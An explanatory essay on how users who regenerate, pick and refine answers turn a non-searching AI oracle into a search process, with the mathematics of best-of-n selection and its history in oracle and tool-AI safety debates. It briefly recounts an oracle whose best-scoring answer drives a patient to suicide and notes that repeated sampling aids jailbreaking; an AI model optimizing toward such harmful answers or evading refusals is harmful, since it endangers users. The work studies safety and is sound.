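# When the user does the searching: repeated querying and selection around an AI oracle that does not search

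## How does a user become the search process around an AI that only answers?

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Researchers have proposed oracles as a safer alternative to systems that act on the world by themselves. Some simpler oracles produce an answer without searching through the alternatives and comparing how each would turn out. A user can make up for that by asking many times, comparing the replies and keeping the best. AI safety researchers have not settled how much this selection changes the result, or whether it can undo the safety that the simpler design was meant to provide.

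Suppose a finance manager at a manufacturing firm asks a chatbot for a plan to cut operating costs by 10% next year. The first plan is to renegotiate supplier contracts and freeze travel. She presses the regenerate button until she has ten plans. Most are variations on the first, but one involves subletting a floor of the office and another involves postponing machine maintenance for eighteen months. The maintenance plan shows the largest first-year saving, so she keeps it. Then she asks the chatbot to shorten it, make it look less risky to the board and find another 2%.

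Search means generating several options, estimating the outcome of each and keeping the one with the best estimate. A program that searched over cost plans would forecast the firm's accounts under all ten and output the one with the best forecast. The chatbot in the example only generated plans, one at a time, and had no access to the other nine when it wrote the tenth. It is a non-searching oracle, a system that answers questions without comparing the outcomes of alternative answers before it replies. The manager compared the plans, which makes her the judge. A program, such as a script that runs tests on code, can also be the judge. Together, the manager and the chatbot carried out a search, even though neither she nor the chatbot's designers would describe it that way.

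Pressing the same button ten times gives ten different plans because a language model draws its words at random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt. The base distribution is the spread of answers the model gives to a fixed prompt when nobody selects among them. If the manager had accepted the first reply, she would have received a typical plan from this distribution, probably something about suppliers. By choosing among the replies, she got an unusual plan from the same model.

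Her choice depended on apparent value, which is how good an answer looks to the judge, while true value is how good it is. The maintenance plan may look excellent in the first-year column and then stop a production line in the second year. Let *q* be the prompt, *p*(*x* | *q*) the base distribution, *A*(*x*) the apparent value and *V*(*x*) the true value. The manager draws *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ from *p* and keeps the one with the largest *A*, so *V* affects her choice only to the extent that *A* tracks it.

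### Three ways of searching by hand

The first half of the manager's session is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing *n* independent answers to one prompt and keeping the one the judge rates highest. Every answer comes from the same base distribution, so she can only end up with a plan the model already had some chance of writing in reply to that prompt. Her taste doesn't affect the answers, so the result would be statistically the same if ten colleagues each asked once and she picked from their answers.

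When she sends the chosen answer back for changes, picks again and repeats this for several rounds, she is hill-climbing by hand. Hill-climbing is an optimization method that keeps moving to a better neighbouring point until no neighbouring point is better. Here, each round adds the chosen draft and her request to the prompt, which changes the distribution of replies. Her requests also contain information about the judge. Once she has typed that the plan should look less risky to the board, the model writes towards that wish.

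Student programmers seem to work this way. *Analysis of Student-LLM Interaction in a Software Engineering Project* (2025) compared the code in students' finished repositories with the code ChatGPT had produced at each point in their conversations. The code that students kept often came from the later stages. The study excluded conversations whose code bore no resemblance to the final product, so it provides little evidence about how often long sessions fail.

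A user who keeps the earlier drafts can also explore by branching. If the third rewrite of the maintenance plan turns out worse than the second, the manager can go back to the second and ask for a different change, or open a new chat to develop the subletting plan from the first batch and later compare the two. Pure hill-climbing doesn't allow this, so a good idea dropped in one round is lost. But branching requires the user to keep track of the branches, which is a burden in long sessions. The data workers in *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026) averaged 29.5 turns per session with a chatbot, and their focus shifted as they went. The study's title suggests how hard it can be to find an earlier result in such a session.

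### Where the non-acting advisor comes from

LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on a forum that hosts much of this debate, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and they found even this narrow design hard to control. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a close relative, "tool AI", in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. Both proposals responded to the worry that a system far more capable than people, acting on a goal its builders had specified slightly wrongly, would reshape the world to fit that goal and nobody could stop it. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even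 if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design.

His remedy was to separate calculating an action from executing it. An agent calculates which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data, and then executes that action. A tool makes the same calculation but displays the action, along with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes and shows the best. A driver who dislikes the route changes a setting and looks at another.

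Karnofsky's tool therefore searches, unlike the non-searching oracle. It does not carry out the action it finds. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute called the proposal a "planning Oracle". His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) reproduced Karnofsky's sketch of the program, a loop that goes through the possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and remembers the best one so far. Such a loop can choose an answer that scores well but that no user would want. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The oracle replies that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost.

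A non-searching oracle has no such loop, so any search for answers of that kind is done by the user. Yudkowsky came close to the resulting problem when he said he had tried to describe precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and had not made much progress.

Later writers have mostly argued over whether advisors can compete with agents and whether anyone could build a safe one, and their definitions usually concern what the system may do to the world. In *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, a post he has since said does not reflect his current thinking, Steve Byrnes suggested the rule that an advanced AI may do nothing except output pixels onto a screen. An auditor could perhaps verify that rule, but it would permit both a system that compares a million plans before printing one and the manager's chatbot. Byrnes also pointed out that people could ask an oracle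 for advice on building a stronger oracle, make the changes themselves and repeat, which is hill-climbing by hand on the oracle's own design.

### How far the pure case still exists

Many chat systems in 2026 do some of the search themselves. Some reason at length before they answer. A model asked for a cost-cutting plan, for example, can list three, estimate the savings from each and discard two before the user sees anything. Others call outside tools, or generate several answers and show only one. Gwern expected something like this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing on general grounds that a sufficiently intelligent advisor will have planning and search built into it, whatever its designers call it.

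The non-searching oracle is thus an idealisation that fits some systems much better than others. It fits text models that reply without a reasoning stage, image generators that turn a prompt and random noise into one picture without weighing it against others, and predictors that return one estimate for each input. Usage data suggest that the first group is still large. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) examined work conversations with its Claude models in its chat product and in Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. Users had switched on extended thinking, which lets the model reason before replying, in 34% of conversations on the tasks of the best-paid occupations and 31% on those of the worst-paid. Roughly two thirds of these conversations therefore ran without it. This is a loose upper bound on non-searching use, since a model can also compare options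 in the text of an ordinary reply.

AI use is moving away from the pure case, in which the user does all the searching. Anthropic describes Claude sessions as increasingly made up of long-running tasks that the model carries out by itself. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, contains a single human prompt. The requests are similar, but the model does any drafting and revising in the Claude Code session.

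A user can also select among the outputs of machines that have already done their own search. In Gwern's account of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance, human players around the turn of the century, not all of them grandmasters, won games by choosing among moves that several engines suggested. By about 2007 the engines had improved so much that victories came increasingly from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. The value of a human judge depended on how the judge compared with the engines, and it declined as the engines improved.

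### How often people iterate

Most conversations are short. *I Need to Find That One Chart* contrasts its own long sessions with two large public collections of chatbot logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, in which conversations average 2.02 and 2.54 turns. Those collections are several years old, but smaller recent samples look similar. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) analysed 194 ChatGPT conversations that 25 college students submitted over two weeks. Students sent at least one follow-up prompt in 61.5% of them. For planning and advice, the category that includes the manager's request, the share was 69.2% and the mean length was 2.81 turns. The researchers asked students to choose chats worth reflecting on, so everyday use may well involve less iteration.

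A follow-up question doesn't necessarily mean the user is making progress. In the same study, conversations of several turns failed, by the students' own account, at 2.5 times the rate of single exchanges, probably because people keep asking when the first answer is poor. The lab results in *Prompt Programming* (2025), where students solved programming problems by dialogue with a model, are consistent with this explanation. Most students in an easy lab succeeded within two to four messages, while in the hardest lab more than a quarter of those who solved a problem needed more than five.

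Users seem to refine their requests more often than they reject an answer outright. *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI in instruct, serve, repeat dynamics?* (2025) analyses 122 labelled conversations by 49 students. Students specified details of what they wanted in 119 of them and disagreed with the model in 25. The study gives an average of 5.95 prompts per conversation, but this looks like a mistake, because 5.95 is the total number of labels (726) divided by 122. The 289 prompts in the study average about 2.4 per conversation, in line with the other samples.

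Anthropic's figures come from far larger samples but need more careful interpretation. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) applied automated classifiers to 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026 and found iteration and refinement in 85.7%. The sample included only substantive chats with several exchanges, so this is not the share of all chats in which people iterate. A better guide to that is the "directive" share in Anthropic's Economic Index, which counts conversations where the user hands over a task and the model completes it without follow-up questions. According to The Decoder, this share fell on Claude.ai from 39% to 32% between the reports published in September 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic puts "augmentation", which covers iterating on a task, getting feedback and learning, at just over half of conversations.

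In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) analyzed a million conversations and found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate and less likely to delegate outright. Their conversations also succeeded three to five percentage points more often, depending on the statistical controls. However, Claude rated whether the conversations succeeded, and people who got little from the product had presumably stopped using it by then.

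The Fluency Index found that users were 9.7 percentage points more likely to iterate when a conversation produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code, than in other conversations. They were also less likely to notice missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question the model's reasoning (3.1). Anthropic's researchers note that users may check the output elsewhere, for instance by running the code. If they do not, the users who select most are judging outputs by how they look.

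These figures all concern follow-up messages, so they are evidence about hill-climbing and, loosely, about branching, but a poor guide to best-of-n. The classifier behind the Fluency Index marks refinement of earlier exchanges, and pressing the regenerate button adds no new message for it to mark. A transcript of the manager's session could show one request, one plan and three revisions, and a count of its turns would miss nine of her ten drafts.

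## How much does picking the best of several answers add?

The board can't tell from the manager's plan that she discarded nine others, but the number she discarded largely determines how unusual the plan is. For best-of-*n*, we can calculate the size of this effect with elementary probability, without knowing what the plans contain.

### The rank of the winner

An answer's rank *u*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the base distribution that the judge rates no higher. A plan with *u* = 0.8 looks at least as good to the manager as 80% of the plans the chatbot would write for her prompt. If no two answers tie, a random answer is equally likely to have any rank, since a tenth of answers fall in the top tenth, another tenth in the next, and so on.

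The best of *n* answers ranks below some value *t* exactly when all *n* answers do. Each does so independently with probability *t*, so the probability that all do is *t*ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the winner's rank, *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹. For a single draw the density is 1 everywhere. For ten draws it is 10·*u*⁹, which is 10 at the top of the ranking and about 0.02 in the middle. Picking from ten therefore makes the chatbot's best plans ten times as likely to reach the board, and its middling plans about a fiftieth as likely.

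An answer with rank *u* beats a fresh answer to the same prompt with probability *u*. The best of *n* answers therefore beats a fresh one with probability equal to its average rank, ∫ *u*·*n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u* = *n*/(*n*+1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a quicker derivation. If we draw *n* + 1 answers and set one aside as the fresh answer, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the other *n* beats the fresh one *n* times out of *n* + 1. Most of the improvement comes from the first few draws. The probability is 67% with two draws, 80% with four and 91% with ten, and the next ninety draws add only eight points.

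### How far selection moves the answer

Because the win rate can't exceed 100%, it barely separates a hundred draws from a thousand. KL divergence separates them better. Here it is the average, over the answers that selection produces, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed their probability. For a winner of rank *u* that factor is the density *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹, so

KL = ∫₀¹ *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹ · log(*n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹) d*u* = log *n* + (*n*−1) · (average of log *u*) = log *n* − (*n*−1)/*n*.

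The last step holds because log *u* averages −1/*n* for the best of *n* draws. The logarithms are natural, so the result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The true divergence can fall far below it when answers repeat. Their smallest example is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a judge who prefers 1. However many draws the judge sees, selection can at most make a 1 certain, which is a divergence of one bit, while the formula grows without limit. The win rate never exceeds 75%, because half of the fresh answers are also 1s and a tie counts as half a win.

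The bound is tight when the same text is unlikely to come up twice. If the model's most likely answer has probability δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2*n*(*n*−1)δ nats. For ten plans of a page each, where any given plan has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing word for word, the error is below 0.02 nats. Later theory, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), therefore uses the formula as an inequality.

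| Answers drawn (*n*) | Chance of beating a fresh answer | KL divergence, upper bound (bits) | log₂ *n* (bits) | Expected gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 3.24 |

The last column gives the average difference in quality between the best of *n* answers and a typical one. It assumes that quality follows a normal distribution across the model's answers and that the judge ranks them perfectly.

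### Why there are two counts of bits

People often say informally that picking one answer from *n* applies log₂ *n* bits of optimization. The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, which scores an outcome by the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good. The score is the base-two logarithm of one over that share, so an outcome exactly at the edge of the top 1/1,024 scores ten bits, and one at the edge of the top tenth scores about 3.3.

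The best of ten answers falls outside the top tenth of the oracle's answers with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A user who wants a top-tenth answer every time has to keep regenerating until an answer clears a fixed bar, a rule that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a share *w* of answers clears the bar, the user needs 1/*w* draws on average, and the KL divergence from the oracle's original distribution is exactly log(1/*w*). When one answer in ten clears the bar, this takes ten draws on average and gives a divergence of 3.3 bits, compared with 2.0 bits for always drawing ten and keeping the best.

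For best-of-*n*, log₂ *n* is an upper bound. The density *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds *n*, so picking from *n* answers can make an answer at most *n* times as likely, and only answers at the very top of the ranking reach that factor. KL divergence is lower because it averages the log of this factor over the winning answers. The difference between the two columns levels off at about 1.4 bits for large *n*.

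*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a forum post that reviews several proposals, averages Yudkowsky's score over the outcomes an action might lead to. On that average, the best of ten answers scores 4.2 bits, but a single unselected answer already scores 1.4 because a random answer sometimes ranks near the top by luck. KL divergence is zero for an unselected answer, so it better measures what the picking adds.

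Both counts depend on a default distribution, and one commenter on the post argues that working out the correct one is tricky and is essentially the whole problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so it scores differently in each. With a chatbot, most of this difficulty goes away because the model's base distribution for the prompt is the natural default. The resulting figure is still relative to one model and one prompt, so a plan that the manager's chatbot would produce once in a thousand draws might be the first thing an experienced cost consultant would suggest.

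The post also points out that a rank-based score ignores how much better one outcome is than another. An answer can rank in the top thousandth and still hardly differ from the average, which is why the table includes its last column.

### What the gain is worth

Suppose the true savings from the chatbot's plans are normally distributed, with an average of 4% of costs and a standard deviation of one percentage point. A manager who could judge the plans perfectly would save about 5.5% by picking the best of ten and 7.2% by picking the best of a thousand. A plan that saves the full 10% is six standard deviations above the average, and only about one plan in a billion is that good. Each tenfold increase in draws adds less than the one before. Going from ten to a hundred adds 0.97 standard deviations, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds 0.73. Extra draws would help more if extreme plans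 were more common than the normal curve implies.

Because the gain grows so slowly, selection is sometimes a poor substitute for a better model. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compared an early checkpoint of a model that writes programs for drawing pictures with later checkpoints that had received more reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs). Best-of-*n* narrowed the gap as *n* grew. By fitting lines to the narrowing gap, the paper estimated that the early checkpoint would catch up only when both drew between a million and 100 million samples. It contrasts this with earlier work on mathematics by Yue and colleagues, who put the crossing point at a hundred to a thousand samples. The two estimates suggest that a user who draws many samples can realistically make up for missing training in only some tasks.

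### A judge who is only partly right

The table assumes a judge whose ratings match true value, and few users are that good. If apparent value *A* and true value *V* are measured in standard deviations from their averages and are jointly normal with correlation *r*, then *V* = *r*·*A* + noise, where the noise is independent of *A*. The noise therefore still averages zero when the judge picks the answer with the largest *A*, so the expected true gain is *r* times the figure in the table.

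A judge with *r* = 0.5 gains 0.77 standard deviations by picking from ten answers, less than a perfect judge gains from three (0.85). Picking from a thousand gains 1.62, about what a perfect judge gets from twelve. The judge with *r* = 0.5 would need to see more than 500 answers to match a perfect judge who sees ten. In the manager's case, a better forecast of what deferred maintenance costs in the second year would probably help more than another hour of regenerating answers.

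The judge cannot see this loss. The winner of ten appears to be 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical answer, but only half of that advantage is real. The judge would rate the winner above a fresh answer 91% of the time, but the winner is actually better only about 70% of the time.

This model of an imperfect judge is optimistic because the true gain in it shrinks but never turns negative. If apparent value stops predicting true value among the most attractive answers, further selection can lower true value. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that picking the top-scoring reply can worsen exploitation of a flawed scoring program.

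Picking the best of several answers can raise average quality and still leave some users worse off. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) tested best-of-*n* on 1,000 prompts from a collection of film reviews, using an imperfect automated judge. As *n* rose from 1 to 32, the average true quality of the chosen answers improved, but the number of unacceptable answers that the judge rated as good rose from 104 to 210. The paper attributes this to hard prompts, for which the model rarely writes an acceptable answer, so extra draws mostly give the judge more chances to accept a bad one.

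### Nearly the best possible trade

Best-of-*n* is close to the best possible trade-off between winning often and staying near what the model normally writes. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the distribution with the highest possible win rate at each level of KL divergence. This optimum multiplies the base probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(*c*·*u*), where the constant *c* sets how strongly it favours high ranks. Best-of-*n* multiplies it by *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹ instead. At equal KL divergence, the two win rates differ by less than one percentage point. The difference is largest at *n* = 2 and shrinks as *n* grows.

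The proof assumes that answers never tie, which is reasonable for long texts but wrong for short ones. Beirami and colleagues also checked a model with only three possible answers, where ties are common, and again found best-of-*n* very close to the optimum.

Regenerating until an answer is good enough does somewhat worse on this measure. Their formulas imply that at 2.0 bits it wins 88% of the time, compared with 91% for the best of ten. But it needs only about four draws on average, so it suits a user who cares more about time than about staying close to the base distribution.

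Because picking the best answer is near-optimal, it changes little in practice apart from what the judge selects for. Gui and colleagues tested this with a small language model, Pythia-2.8b, and an automated judge. Best-of-*n* hardly affected the average length of the model's replies, while two common methods of training on preferences nearly doubled it when used to reach a comparable win rate.

The same experiment gives a reason to be careful with KL divergence as a gauge. The trained models' replies differed greatly in length, which a user would notice at once, but the estimated divergences barely reflected this.

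The value of best-of-*n* also depends on the judge, because the method is just as efficient at finding answers that a mistaken or malicious judge prefers. Beirami and colleagues note that this helps explain why repeated sampling works for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce material its developers trained it to refuse.

### When the answers barely differ

The last column of the table is in standard deviations of the base distribution, so the gain in money or quality depends on how much the answers vary. If the true savings of the ten cost plans had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, the best plan would still beat a fresh one 91% of the time, but it would save just 0.15 points more than the average plan.

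*LabInstruct* (2026) is a benchmark for models that generate instructional videos of laboratory procedures. The researchers generated three videos with each model for each of 40 tasks and kept the best by the benchmark's overall score. MiniMax H3 gained 2.5 points, from 55.3 to 57.8, while Seedance 2.0 gained 14.0 and Wan 3.0 gained 11.1. MiniMax H3's first video was the best, or tied for best, in 95% of tasks, compared with about a third expected if scores never tied. MiniMax H3 led the other two models on single samples but fell behind both when each had three tries, so the best model for someone who accepts the first result may not be the best for someone who regenerates.

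For text, much of the evidence suggests that repeated answers from the models people use vary little. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found a lack of variety across 14 language models. Asked for a random city in the world, GPT-5.5 kept answering Valparaíso, Chile. A user who regenerates that answer ten times has, in effect, one answer to choose from. Beirami and colleagues found the same problem with a prompt for the capital of France, for which the KL formula already gave far too high a value at twenty draws.

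The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant partly explains why the gain from picking is limited. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) drew ten replies per prompt from two versions of the model Llama-3-8B. The raw version gave 3.15 times as many distinct kinds of answer, and the assistant version scored 5.95 times higher on quality. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, cites several findings that reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied. It also cites theoretical work in which a common form of that training and best-of-*n* both change the probabilities of a base model's outputs. On that view, the developer has already done some of the selecting, so the user starts from a better average and has less to gain by picking.

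Selection also cannot recover answers that the model never generated. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tested methods that choose a varied set of outputs from a larger pool, on a task in which a text has several correct interpretations. On average, the pools contained at most 42% of those interpretations, so no selection method could have covered more than that.

### Getting more variety

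Raising a model's temperature setting flattens its probabilities so that unlikely words come up more often, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that much of the shifted probability goes to words that spoil the answer. Good alternatives rank far down the model's list, mixed in with bad ones, so no cutoff can keep them and exclude the bad ones. Larger models were only slightly better at separating them.

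Asking several different models may help less than expected. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each open-ended prompt in a set. If every model had its own style and ideas, the 50 most similar answers to a prompt would all come from one model. On average, they came from about eight models.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which makes almost any set of answers look uniform. Some of the effect survived a stricter comparison. They leave open whether the hivemind is real, but found that changing the prompt reliably raises measured variety.

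A more technical way to get varied answers leaves the prompt unchanged. Independent draws can cluster by chance, so *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) spaces out the random numbers used to generate a batch of answers. Each individual answer still follows the base distribution. Sato tested this on questions such as what people usually do before leaving for work, where 43 of 100 people say shower, 30 say breakfast and 7 say lock the door. A model that keeps answering "shower" scores 43, and one that gives all three answers scores 80. With three answers per question, spacing raised coverage of the human answers by two to four percentage points over independent draws. The models were small, and the gain is modest for the manager's purposes because spacing cannot add a plan the chatbot would almost never write.

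Changing the prompt can do that, but it also changes the base distribution. If the manager asks for ten plans that nobody on the board would think of, the table still shows how far her choice moves her from a typical reply to that request, but not how far that reply is from what the chatbot would have written for her original request.

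## What changes when the chosen answer is sent back for another round?

When the manager sends the maintenance plan back to the chatbot, her second choice builds on her first. Extra draws in a single batch bring smaller and smaller gains, but a new round can add as much as the one before.

### One batch of forty or ten rounds of four

Suppose she is willing to read forty plans and can judge them perfectly. If she draws all forty at once and keeps the best, she gains about 2.2 standard deviations over a typical plan. She could instead draw four, keep the best, ask for four variations on it, and repeat this for ten rounds in total. Picking the best of four gains 1.03 standard deviations each round, so the total can reach about 10.3. But the standard deviation in this second case is the spread of the changes the chatbot makes within a round, which is usually smaller than the spread of its fresh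 plans.

The two totals differ because a new plan in a batch has to beat all the others, while a variation on the last winner only has to beat that winner. The fortieth plan in a batch beats the other thirty-nine one time in forty. If a change is as likely to help as to harm, at least one of four variations on a winner improves on it 15 times out of 16.

The variations can therefore be much more alike than fresh plans and still beat the single batch. The first round picks among fresh plans and gains 1.03. The other nine rounds must add 1.13 to match the batch, which requires a spread only about 12% as large as that of fresh plans. In theory, smaller rounds also gain the most per plan read. Forty plans gain 11.3 step-sized standard deviations as twenty rounds of two, but only 6.2 as four rounds of ten. This comparison leaves out the time spent writing each new request and waiting for replies,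 which favours larger batches.

The ordering is the same in bits. The KL divergence for one best-of-40 choice is at most 3.9 bits. Each best-of-four choice adds at most 0.92 bits, so ten rounds can add up to 9.2 bits, relative to what the chatbot would have produced if she had picked at random in every round.

### When the rounds stop adding up

The figure of 10.3 is based on the assumptions that the variations in round ten differ from each other as much as those in round one, that the effects of successive changes add up, and that the manager's judgement stays accurate. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail. Every figure is a true gain, measured in standard deviations of the chatbot's fresh plans. In the first round, the manager always picks among fresh plans.

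| Situation | Ten rounds of four | One batch of forty |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold, and variations are as varied as fresh plans | 10.3 | 2.2 |
| Variations are a quarter as varied as fresh plans | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| The variety halves every round | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Each rewrite keeps 90% of the chosen plan's lead | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Each rewrite keeps 50% of the lead | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Variations are a quarter as varied, and the judge makes large errors | 1.3 | 1.5 |

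The variety among the answers runs out if the chatbot settles on one plan and then changes only the wording. If that variety halves every round, the total improvement stays below 2.1 standard deviations, however many rounds the user continues.

The two rows on rewriting are for a chatbot that drifts back towards its usual answer. Each rewrite keeps part of the chosen plan's lead over a typical plan, and fresh variation makes up the rest. If 90% of the lead is kept, the gain levels off at 4.5 standard deviations, because by then each round loses as much as her choice adds. If half is kept, it levels off at 1.8, and she would have done better to read all forty plans at once. The effects of two changes can also fail to add up because the ideas overlap. Postponing machine maintenance and cutting the maintenance team both save money on the same repairs, so the second change is worth less once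 the plan includes the first.

In the last row, the manager's error in judging each plan is as large as the spread of fresh plans. She can still see large differences, but not the effects of small revisions. A manager with shaky judgement is therefore better off comparing plans that differ a lot than polishing one of them. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes a similar problem in reasoning systems that answer the same question many times. A correct answer turns up more often as the samples accumulate, but there is a limit to how well the system can choose it.

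The arithmetic also treats the chatbot's changes as random. If the chatbot understands her requests, the average variation is better than the answer she sent back, even before she picks one.

### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders also select over many rounds, and they have a standard formula for the result:

*R* = *h*² · *S*

The selection differential *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their own generation. The response *R* is how far the next generation's average exceeds the current one's. The heritability *h*², a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the parents' lead that their offspring inherit. It is below 1 because a tall plant may owe some of its height to growing in a sunny spot, and its offspring don't inherit that advantage.

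Suppose the manager's first four plans appear to save 4% on average and the best appears to save 5%, so *S* is one percentage point. She sends that plan back and the next four average 4.4%, so *R* is 0.4 points and the heritability is 0.4. If this continued for ten rounds, the average plan would improve by four points.

Some of the lost 0.6 points may never have been real, because she may have misread a figure in the winning plan, a mistake that does not carry over to the new plans. The chatbot may also have dropped the best part of the plan when it rewrote it. If her misjudgment is the only source of loss, *h*² equals *r*², where *r* is the correlation between apparent and true value. The equation then gives the same result as for a single batch, where an imperfect judge gets *r* times the gain of a perfect one.

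A consistent mistake, unlike a random one, favors the same kind of plan in every round. If she always overlooks repair costs in the second year, plans that hide those costs will keep looking better to her. This counts as inheritance in the equation, which describes whatever trait the breeder selects for, in this case apparent value.

Breeders usually keep many parents in each generation, partly to preserve variety. A user who sends back one answer keeps a single parent, so nearly all the new variety has to come from the model.

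### How many bits the picks supply

In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2025) estimated how much information he had put into one illustration, a staring eye in a jar made with the image generator Midjourney. He went through five to ten rounds, choosing one of four images each time. Each choice carries at most two bits, so the rounds supplied under 20. His text prompt of about eight words also supplied under 20. He estimated that his earlier ratings of more than 9,000 images, which Midjourney uses to learn a user's taste, added under 13 bits, and a style reference under 9. Two finishing edits added about three more, for a total under 65 bits. He estimated that a careless blog illustration contains fewer than 10.

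The entry for the ratings is the least reliable, because it treats 9,000 separate ratings as one choice among 9,000 options. Gwern says all the figures are upper bounds because his choices were probably quite predictable. If an observer could guess his pick from four images 90% of the time, with the remaining chance split evenly, each pick would carry about 0.6 bits instead of two, and ten rounds would give about 6 bits.

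He also argues that a perfect model, showing four images at a time, could reach the exact image he wanted in fewer than 30 rounds. Thirty rounds at two bits each give only 60 bits, so the claim relies on the true total being below his bound of 65. It also requires a model that designs its four options to split the remaining possibilities evenly, as a good player of twenty questions does with each question. But if the model draws the four images at random, choosing the best one shifts the result by at most 0.9 bits, and at that rate 65 bits would take about 70 rounds.

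In real sessions, users waste many of their picks. Gwern thinks he wasted most of the roughly 25 bits he used for selection, repainting and enlargement, because many of the images he rejected were malformed or missed the point. He guesses that his illustration contained about six times the information of a typical blog image and took perhaps a hundred times the effort.

### How long people keep going

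Computer scientists studied this kind of use for decades before chatbots. In interactive evolutionary computation, a program generates a set of candidates, a person chooses among them, and the program mutates and combines the chosen ones to make the next set. In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Takagi (2001) surveys about 250 papers on uses from computer graphics to fitting hearing aids. He traces the research to Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 bred insect-like drawings by repeatedly picking the ones he liked.

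In the survey, Takagi describes fatigue as the main practical limit and says normal use rarely lasts beyond 10 or 20 generations. Each generation also has few candidates, because pictures have to fit on a screen and people have to remember sounds while they compare them. Researchers have found ways to make the judging less tiring. In GenJam, a program that breeds jazz melodies, the listener presses a "good" or "bad" button while the music plays, because rating whole melodies takes too long (Takagi 2002, the Japanese version of the survey).

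The survey reports less concern about inconsistent judges. People rate the same picture differently at different times, but simulations that used measured human inconsistency showed little effect on the search. Takagi's explanation is that the user is looking for a region rather than one exact point, since any two results the user can't tell apart are equally good. This fits matters of taste better than cost plans, because two plans can look the same to the manager and have very different consequences.

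Rounds of picking can also make up for a lack of skill. In one experiment that Takagi describes, people adjusted three lights to make a computer-generated woman look, for example, gloomy or cheerful. Picking among candidates helped people with little or no design experience, but it gave experienced designers, who already knew what they wanted to change, no significant advantage over setting the lights by hand.

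The program can reduce user fatigue by running some rounds without the user. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues asked the user to pick a favourite from a small subset only once every few generations, which cut the number of judgements tenfold compared with a standard system. But the program then does part of the selecting, so the user no longer does all the searching.

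Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, divided the work among many people. A user saw 15 images, chose the most appealing, and got 15 new ones made by mutating and mating the chosen images. Anyone could continue from an image someone else had published. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that within three years the site had more than 7,500 published images from over 155,000 selections.

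Published images went through an average of 20 generations in their final session, with a median of 11. Including the earlier sessions they built on, the average was 151 generations. If users had chosen exactly one image from 15 each time, a median session would have added at most 28 bits and an average lineage at most about 390. The session figures exclude everyone who gave up without publishing, so they overstate how long a typical visitor continued. Most visitors showed little interest in evolving images, while one user published over 2,500.

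Secretan and colleagues point out that only 1.97% of Picbreeder's top-rated images took 20 generations or fewer, and conclude that a single user would have been unlikely to reach the rest. This is less impressive because long lineages were normal on the site, for mediocre images as well as good ones. Top-rated images had an average of 154 generations behind them, almost the same as the 151 for all published images, and the correlation between an image's generations and its average rating was only 0.088.

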